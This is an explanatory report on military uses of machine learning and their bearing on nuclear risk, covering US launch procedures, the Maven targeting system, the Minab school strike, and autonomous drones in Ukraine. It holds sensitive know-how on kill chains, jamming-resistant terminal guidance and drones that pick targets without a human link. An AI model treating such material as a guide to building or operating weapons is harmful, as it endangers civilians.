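# Military machine learning and nuclear risk: current uses and how the risks are classified

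## How nuclear forces are commanded and what keeps them from being used

Machine learning is software whose behaviour engineers fit to data rather than write out as rules. Armed forces use it to recognise objects in imagery, build target lists, draft plans, guide drones and defend networks. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), all nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have shown interest in bringing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into their militaries. Most of these uses are outside nuclear forces, but even those can change the chance that a government fires a nuclear weapon, as can the uses inside them. The effect depends on arrangements far older than the software: how a state learns that it is under attack, who may order a launch, how many minutes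 that person has, and what reasons there are to wait.

Nuclear-armed states rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by ensuring that any attacker would suffer unacceptable harm. The threat is credible only if the government can detect an attack, reach a decision and get an order to its forces while the attack is under way. The sensors, people, networks and procedures for this make up nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

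*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) sets out the "always/never" rule that the Pentagon applies to these systems. When the president orders a launch, crews must always be able to carry it out, even over damaged networks. Weapons must never launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. These requirements conflict because locks and codes that stop an unauthorised launch also add ways for an authorised launch to fail, and a faster command chain leaves less time to catch a mistake.

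### From a launch to an order

US infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile while its engines burn, and ground radars track it later in its flight. The Pentagon wants both kinds of evidence before it declares an attack, a requirement it calls "dual phenomenology". Because the two sources are independent and work on different physical principles, a single fault or a trick of the light is unlikely to produce a false warning from both. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), software compares the incoming data with preset thresholds, such as the strength of a heat signature, and generates an alert when the data exceed them. Command centres then check the alert against other sources.

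In Michigan Public's *Here's what experts say 'A House of Dynamite' gets wrong (and right)* (2025), the independent scholar Stephen Schwartz described a first call in which duty officers assess the threat. If they validate it, a second call brings in senior officials, and the president if one of those officials asks. An aide who is always near the president carries a satchel that reportedly contains a book of prepared strike plans. The president can choose one or, if there is time, ask for an alternative from Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. After the president proves their identity with a personal code, the Pentagon sends the order to the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

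The 2026 primers give few timings beyond detection "within minutes". In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, laid out the following more specific schedule for a Russian attack with long-range missiles. NORAD is the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
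| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust and send the data to warning teams |
| 4 | Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
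| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to execute and authenticates |
| 18 to 20 | The war room formats and transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | US missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |

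On this schedule, the president is already on the call when the first radar reports arrive, but Saltini and colleagues write that an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. The accounts are compatible if the early call is provisional, though confirmation and deliberation would still have to fit into the same few minutes.

Analysts disagree about how long the president would have to decide. Blair's schedule allows about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts the figure at two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time officers need to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles. These are outsiders' reconstructions, and their spread shows how little can be settled from the public record. All of them assume a missile flight time of about thirty minutes. Missiles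 from a submarine near the US coast might arrive in half that time, which on Blair's schedule would be before the president had finished deliberating. A limited attack, or a nuclear war that grew out of a regional conflict, might leave much more time.

### Second strikes and strategic stability

A state that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability. The US capability depends mainly on submarines, which are hard to find, and partly on bombers, which can leave their bases early in a crisis. Missiles in silos lack such protection because their positions are fixed and known. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Things to Know Before Watching A House of Dynamite* describes them as "sitting ducks".

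Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Secure second-strike forces on both sides produce it, because neither rival gains by going first if the other can still devastate it in return. If one state acquires the means to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a counterforce attack, it may be tempted to try, and the rival has a reason to fire before it loses the chance. A 2008 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, *Dangerous Thresholds*, found such "use-or-lose" pressures in states that have only recently acquired nuclear weapons, because at first they lack forces that would survive an attack.

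In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that a government which expects an imminent nuclear attack may see a pre-emptive strike on its opponent's nuclear forces as its best option, whether or not the opponent really plans to attack. Distance also matters, because a missile fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan arrives sooner and leaves the target government less time to find out what is happening.

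### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Few analysts expect a nuclear war to begin with a surprise attack in peacetime. Most see a greater danger in miscalculation, or in escalation from a conventional war or a crisis, according to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations. Escalation means that a conflict grows in intensity or scope until it crosses a threshold that at least one side considers critical.

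Deliberate escalation is a choice, as when a government that is losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into stopping. Inadvertent escalation follows from an intentional act that was not expected to cross the opponent's threshold. For example, an air force bombs a target for conventional reasons and unintentionally damages part of the enemy's nuclear deterrent, and the enemy concludes that a nuclear attack is under way. Accidental escalation follows from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. According to Blair, Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one during an exercise. No launch followed, but a crew that had acted on the order would have started a war by accident.

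The RAND study recommends a different remedy for each kind of escalation. It recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, which means making the opponent expect to lose more than it gains. Deterrence does little against inadvertent escalation, because the side that escalates doesn't realize it is crossing a threshold, so the study recommends finding out where the other side's thresholds lie and stating one's own. It recommends training, clear rules of engagement and firm control over forces to prevent accidents. The study also observes that people, not weapons, escalate conflicts, but adds that technology which lets a force fight with more speed and range lets it cross thresholds faster.

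### Who may order a launch, and when

The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons and needs no one's consent. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must carry it out if it is legal, and the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. President Truman introduced sole authority after the Second World War to limit the discretion of generals. Since the 1960s, the weapons have also had electronic locks, called permissive action links, that block unauthorised use.

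According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia's system also serves a single decision-maker. India and Pakistan have collective bodies under their prime ministers. India's is a Political Council supported by an Executive Council, and Pakistan's is the National Command Authority, whose Strategic Plans Division is in charge of nuclear matters.

A no-first-use policy is a declaration that a state will use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China has one. India's 2003 doctrine contains a similar pledge, with an exception for chemical and biological attacks. The United States and Russia reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first and would consider doing so in response to some non-nuclear threats. A no-first-use pledge is easy to make and an opponent cannot verify it, but Chernavskikh and Palayer think a state that has made one may be less inclined to escalate.

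Launch on warning means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before those missiles land. American officials usually call this "launch under attack". The United States keeps the option open and has missiles ready to launch within minutes, but no rule obliges the president to use it. The president could instead "ride out" the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 permits launch on warning, because its conditions for nuclear use include reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. The Pentagon reported in 2021 that China intended to adopt a launch-on-warning posture. This would be consistent with China's pledge of no first use, since the enemy's missiles would already be in the air, but keeping the pledge would depend on the warning being accurate.

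Critics of launch on warning point to several false warnings during the Cold War. A president who had acted on one of them within thirty minutes would have started a global nuclear war, and nobody can recall a missile after launch, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Breaking Down A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE* stresses. Supporters reply that the president can always wait, that a president would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that an enemy is easier to deter if it must plan for both a prompt and a delayed response. Congress took up the dispute in the defence authorisation act for 2019, requesting a study of ways to give the president more time. Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out the study in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. Under one proposal, the president would decide during the attack but order the forces to wait until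 a set time, though Dumbacher thinks this is unlikely to be adopted.

On Blair's schedule, U.S. submarines do not begin to fire until 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already landed. The pressure to launch sooner therefore comes from the possible loss of the silo-based missiles and, more importantly in the Congressional Research Service's account, the command system. Submarines that survive an attack still need an order, and Cortino and Murphy report that experts frequently question whether the communications links would last. This is probably the best argument for a prompt launch, but it also supports building sturdier links, which would not expose anyone to a launch on false warning.

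### Programmed rules and machine learning

Automation, the use of machines for tasks people would otherwise perform, entered this chain long before machine learning. A programmer who automates part of a warning system specifies the rule in advance, such as sending an alert if a heat source is brighter than a certain value and climbs along a ballistic path. Anyone with access can read the rule, and the same input always gives the same output. Both superpowers used such software in their nuclear command systems during the Cold War. According to SIPRI, this software identifies launches for human operators to validate, passes launch orders along secure channels and helps to target and guide missiles. Saltini and colleagues also list software that tracks the readiness of forces and composes an authenticated launch message once a person has decided. The weakness of written rules is that programmers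 must keep revising them as circumstances change.

In machine learning, a system learns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Developers give an algorithm many examples, such as infrared images labelled "missile" or "not a missile", and the algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. The resulting model can then use those parameters to classify new images. Deep learning, the most popular method of the past decade, does this with many-layered neural networks. Its products include large language models, which can summarise text, answer questions and draft plans.

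Writers on nuclear weapons often use "AI" to cover both software that follows programmed rules and software that learns its rules from data. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades, but most of that record comes from software with programmed rules, so it offers little reassurance about software that learns.

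Either kind of software can make two kinds of error. A false alarm reports an attack that is not happening, and a missed detection fails to report a real one. Blair gave the example of stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast, which would probably go undetected all the way to their targets. For a given sensor and model, reducing one error increases the other, because a lower alert threshold catches more real missiles but also flags more harmless heat sources. The trade-off is worse because attacks are so rare. A system that examines 10,000 harmless events a year and misjudges only one in 10,000 would still produce about one false alarm a year, while no state has yet launched a nuclear missile at another.

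That lack of real attacks creates a problem specific to machine learning. Models are brittle, meaning they can fail, sometimes badly, on inputs unlike their training data. Developers can train a warning model on missile tests, space launches and simulations, but they have no data from an actual nuclear attack, and Dumbacher names the shortage of high-quality data as a notable obstacle. A model might therefore perform very well in trials and still fail in a real attack, with little sign beforehand that it would.

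Learned models are also opaque, in that their parameters do not translate into reasons a person can check. Mishra and Reiner write that nuclear planners have historically given priority to systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting. On Blair's schedule, the warning teams have three minutes between the first satellite detection and their first statement of confidence. In that time they could look up which threshold a programmed alarm had crossed, but not work out why a neural network had raised one.

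## From sensor data to target lists

Nuclear planners have been wary of models whose reasoning they cannot check, but commanders of conventional forces have adopted such models quickly, especially to find and choose targets. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that organises information, predicts events or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. US forces relied on it heavily in the air campaign they began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

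### How Maven turns data into a strike

Officers call the steps from detecting a target to destroying it the "kill chain". *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes the version that the US Army practises with Maven. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard any they cannot lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire. Without Maven, staff do this by hand, which Probasco considers inefficient and prone to error.

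In the war on Iran, Maven took in radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Bloomberg reporters, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the number of data inputs at more than 150. Some images in such systems come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud.

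Computer vision models then mark objects in the images, typically by drawing a box around each one, attaching a label such as "vehicle" and scoring how well the object fits the label. The software shows only detections above a chosen score, so users face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections as the designers of missile warning systems. Maven's users choose which algorithms to run, and analysts review the images the system highlights. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that commanders once waited hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes, with the detections already marked.

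The next step is fusion, in which the software puts detections, intercepted signals and existing intelligence records on one map. If an image shows a possible missile launcher and a receiver picks up a military radar at the same coordinates, an analyst has better grounds for calling the site an air defence battery. But the map also carries over any errors in the older records. A building that an analyst classified as a barracks ten years ago will still appear as one unless a person or another program corrects the entry.

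Commanders can use the fused data to list targets by type, such as radar stations or communications nodes, and rank them by strategic importance. Klare writes that Maven gained this ability after the Pentagon combined it with Claude, Anthropic's large language model, in late 2024. Users could also ask the system questions in ordinary language. Anthropic did not want Claude used for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred the company from military work and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

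For each target, Maven identifies the friendly unit in the best position to strike and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. It then passes the request up the chain of command for approval. The process has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, and Maven now works between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. After a strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so a site that survived can quickly be targeted again.

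Maven's object detectors and language model use machine learning, but its map, approval workflow and access controls are largely conventional software. Some of Maven's advantage comes from this conventional software, which gives users easier access to data. Probasco points out that Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite data before they had Maven.

### From drone video to a funded programme

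The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Its analysts had more video than they could watch, and they were searching it frame by frame for objects that might be visible only for a moment, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up the project team under the Marine colonel Drew Cukor. By December 2017 the project had 150,000 hand-labelled images for training its first models, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. Google was the original contractor, but it did not renew the contract after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. Palantir later became the main supplier.

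The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to turn a tool for watching video into one for targeting. It held a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers attended, changed the software on a 90-day cycle and checked at the next exercise whether the changes had worked. At least 21 companies contributed. Probasco credits the generals in charge with judging the project by how efficiently soldiers could target rather than by whether the software met a development schedule.

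Maven spread quickly beyond the Army. In May 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to give thousands of users at five combatant commands access to the tools. Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or in a field such as transport. The Pentagon raised the ceiling of its contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to make Maven a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding. By then every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

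The combatant commands include Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. If "every" is literal, Maven is already in use there, although Bloomberg Government's wording suggests that it meant the regional commands. Use at that headquarters would not in itself make Maven part of NC3, because Strategic Command also does conventional planning and ordinary staff work. But it would bring Maven closer to NC3 than its description as a conventional targeting tool implies.

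More than 100,000 people were using Maven by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps widened access across the service (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* (UA.News) reports that only selected Marine units could use it before then, and only over a classified network. Many of the new users will never choose a target, because the Pentagon is extending the software to logistics, force readiness and budgeting.

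### Staff savings and recognition accuracy

In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and was considered the most efficient in US military history. Probasco published the comparison in an August 2024 brief, after interviewing soldiers and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. An exercise is easier than a war, and the brief does not compare how often each cell chose the wrong target. The hundredfold reduction in staff also reflects twenty years of improvements in networks and sensors, so it does not measure what machine learning alone contributed.

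A senior targeting officer gave a more modest estimate, cited on Wikipedia, of about 80 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Army leaders want to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike a target. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

There is less public evidence on recognition accuracy. Bloomberg News reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was correct about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Probasco gives no percentages but also reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Nuclear planners worry about this kind of brittleness, but an army can at least collect more pictures of tanks in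 snow and test the model again.

A commander also needs more than one percentage to judge a model's accuracy. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks, and a model marks 60 of them as tanks, along with 40 lorries. It has found 60 per cent of the tanks, a measure called recall, and 60 per cent of the objects it marked are tanks, a measure called precision. If another model found the same 60 tanks but also marked 600 lorries, its recall would be the same, but only one in eleven of its marks would be right. Low recall lets enemy forces escape, while low precision puts the wrong objects on the target list unless a person removes them. The 2024 figures resemble recall, and they predate two years of development. No figures of either kind appear to be public for the models that US forces used over Iran, although Stanley has said that the Pentagon tests its algorithms diligently.

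### The 2026 campaign against Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Defence officials said Maven helped identify and strike more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Pigman cites. A White House tally of 8 April put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base.

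These are counts of targets that US forces hit, and they do not show how many of them Maven found. Analysts already knew of many Iranian bases, which they had studied for years before the war. Maven more clearly sped up preparation. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours drawing up lists of proposed targets and checking how each fitted the aims of the operation. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review of the Minab school strike told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Once staff can draw up lists that quickly, the supply of weapons may limit strikes more than planning does. Stanley said the war had exposed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

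Use of the system rose even faster than the number of strikes. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that month-to-month use during the campaign grew by 38 per cent on unclassified networks and by 89 per cent on classified ones. Peak daily use rose by 4,425 per cent and reached about 20 billion tokens on one day.

Breaking Defense mistakenly describes tokens as mathematical operations. A token is a unit of text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one, and a large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes. At the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token, 20 billion tokens is about 15 billion words, or what 80,000 very heavy chatbot users would use in a day. If that day was the peak the Pentagon used to calculate its percentage, the earlier peak was about 440 million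 tokens.

Use rose by 89 per cent while tokens rose 45-fold, which suggests that people were giving language models far longer documents, or running automated agents that call a model many times for one task. The token count includes text that goes into a model as well as text that comes out. Staff also used the models to summarise intelligence reports and draft courses of action, so the token count is a poor guide to how much targeting the software did.

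### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, while Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

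The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that it had been walled off from the base and given new entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. A US analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. Staff entered the site into Maven with the old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

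In March 2026, US officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on outdated intelligence and human error. In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation spoke to Bloomberg. They again cited outdated intelligence first, but added the rush to finalise targets, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, and too much reliance on Maven. Some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected the software to flag old or inconsistent information, though the officials could not explain why.

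Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which addresses the failure the investigators described. An anonymous person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Signs of the school had been visible from space for almost a decade, and software that compared recent images with the database entry might have flagged the discrepancy.

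The two explanations are compatible. In both, the original error was a database entry that people had failed to correct, not a vision model mistaking a school for a barracks, so better recognition accuracy would not have fixed it. According to the later account, there were also fewer chances to catch the error because Central Command's civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the site, although the officials were unsure whether a review would have saved the school. This account may change because it relies on anonymous sources describing an unpublished report.

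Independent experts working for the UN Human Rights Council judged the strike more harshly, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) quotes them describing the school as "clearly identifiable". According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the nearby base. This agrees with the Pentagon officials' account that the school was on the target list by mistake. The State Department rejected the findings. The United States had not accepted responsibility by then, and in October Pentagon officials planned to hold back their own report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits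 Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

Outdated records caused such errors long before machine learning. In 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav military agency but had its location wrong, and that the databases they checked did not contain the embassy's new address. China, which has nuclear weapons, did not accept that explanation. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the Minab strike carried no risk of nuclear retaliation. In a war with a nuclear-armed opponent, an outdated record that listed a nuclear facility as an ordinary barracks could lead to inadvertent escalation, and faster targeting would leave less time to notice the error.

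### Israeli systems and NATO's version of Maven

Israel's armed forces used machine learning to produce targets on a large scale before the United States did so in Iran. One system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine generated 100 a day during the war of May 2021.

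The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024, citing six intelligence officers, that a second system, Lavender, scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. According to the report, the army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

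Even if the officers' figure is correct, it does not show that Lavender was more accurate than Maven, which scored 60 per cent on tanks. A soldier who gets close enough can check whether an object is a tank, but membership of an armed group is a judgement about a person's associations and behaviour, so the measured accuracy depends on whom the army counts as a member. A looser definition would raise the score without making the system better at finding fighters. Public accounts of Maven in Iran mostly concern sites and equipment, which are easier to verify, though Klare's list of target types also includes senior commanders.

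NATO also uses a version of Maven. Its procurement agency bought the software from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's military operations, and NATO said the purchase took only six months. In an article that CSET summarises, Sophie Mayo, Emelia Probasco and Lauren Kahn argue that Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand can learn from NATO's rapid adoption of such systems. The software suits an alliance because it can restrict what each user sees by role and security clearance, which helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023.

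There is no public record of NATO's version being used in combat, so its effect on the speed or accuracy of the alliance's targeting is unknown. In a war with Russia, NATO's main potential opponent, the alliance's target lists would cover the territory of a nuclear-armed state, unlike the lists for Gaza and Iran.

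## Drones, staff work, cyber operations and logistics

Targeting software such as Maven runs in headquarters and sends its output to a person at a screen. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have also put machine learning into weapons, mainly to counter jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video over a radio link, which the enemy can drown out, often when the drone is close to its target. Both armies have therefore given some drones more autonomy, the ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or engaging a target, without a person directing each step.

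### Holding a target without a radio link

Terminal guidance covers the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight. The pilot finds a target in the video from the drone's camera and locks on to it. Software on board then follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues its attack on the target the pilot chose, but the pilot can no longer call it off.

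Drone guidance software can be simple. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Russian Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages. Its guidance follows a moving object that contrasts with the background but does not classify it, so the pilot has to tell a tank from a tractor. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has this feature. Early Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each and the best-equipped ones about $5,000, compared with about $50,000 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian drone. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

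Manufacturers' claims need checking against footage and wreckage. Zala Aero says its Lancet hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, apparently with software flying the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. Evidence of software guidance is stronger for the Geran, Russia's version of the long-range Iranian Shahed drone. Shevchuk, in *Russia is deploying new ‘Geran-Siker’ drones*, cites Ukrainian experts who say a new vision module keeps it on a locked target after it loses contact with its operator.

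Ukrainian troops were using terminal guidance in late 2025, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. In September 2026, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reported ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year. It gave no starting number, so the total may still be small.

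The ministry also tested guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. This standard is lenient, since a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. A pass rate of six in seven fits a hit rate of roughly three in four. The ministry did not mention jamming or decoys in its description of the test.

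Drones can also avoid jamming without machine learning, by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight and limits endurance, but it leaves the pilot in control until impact.

### Finding the way without satellites

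Jamming also blocks satellite positioning, which a drone needs on longer flights. The Russian V2U, an attack drone with a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres, can navigate by camera instead. Its crew loads photographs of the terrain before launch, and software compares them with the camera view in flight to work out where the drone is, according to Ukrainian intelligence findings in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*. The drone also carries a downward-facing laser sensor, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) suggests that this lets it match the shape of the ground against a stored profile.

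Cruise missiles navigated in both ways during the Cold War, but a commercial minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars can now do the matching. Ukraine has comparable equipment. Its forces attack Russian convoys with the US-designed Hornet drone, which can apparently pilot itself over Russian-held territory, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. According to the BBC, AI tools probably also assisted Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025.

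The V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, so an operator could reach them in flight. Those it recovered that October and November had no communications equipment. Without a link, there is no signal to jam, but an operator cannot correct the drone's mistakes. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians, and expects armies to need operators for some time.

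### Choosing targets and flying in groups

Removing the link makes it harder to keep a person in charge of the final choice. The V2U reportedly searches for targets using a trained version of YOLOv5, an openly available object-detection network. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others and found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas. The drone belonged to a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drone's computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could inspect its terrain images and the code that listed what it had been trained to recognise.

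They believe that a person programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software picked a target such as a propane tank. If so, "fully autonomous" describes only the last decision, because a person decided where to attack. The planner of a cruise missile strike also decides where to attack, but the missile flies to a point the planner has entered. The drones were Molniyas, the same inexpensive family whose standard guidance needs a pilot to pick the target.

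The account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but reporters did photograph the minicomputers in two other drones. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. There may have been earlier cases, since Bondar had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties in April.

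Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the country is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Ukraine's defence ministry maintains that a human decides on every strike. Some Ukrainian developers are cautious for practical reasons. DevDroid, for example, makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people, but it has not enabled automatic firing because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers may wear the same uniform.

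Activists at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 also described isolated use without a wide rollout, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that AI had not yet revolutionized the battlefield. That still holds for drones that choose their own targets, but terminal guidance has since become ordinary equipment.

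Coordination between drones is less advanced. V2Us fly in groups of two to about six and carry visual markings, apparently so that each can follow the others by camera without radio. A true swarm would also divide up the work, for example by sending another drone to a target when the first one misses. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted such a swarm since 2021, with a large drone directing up to ten small ones. Bondar found no sign that Russia had fielded one, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen one.

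The case for automation is stronger in air defence, because a jet-powered Geran flies at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes a Ukrainian interceptor drone that shot down a Shahed in a combat trial. The operator selected the target with one click, and software handled about 95 per cent of the interception.

### Language models for staff work

Far more service members use machine learning to write documents than to fly drones. The Pentagon opened a portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Users type a request and can attach files, and they are supposed to check the large language model's draft before sending it on. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified information.

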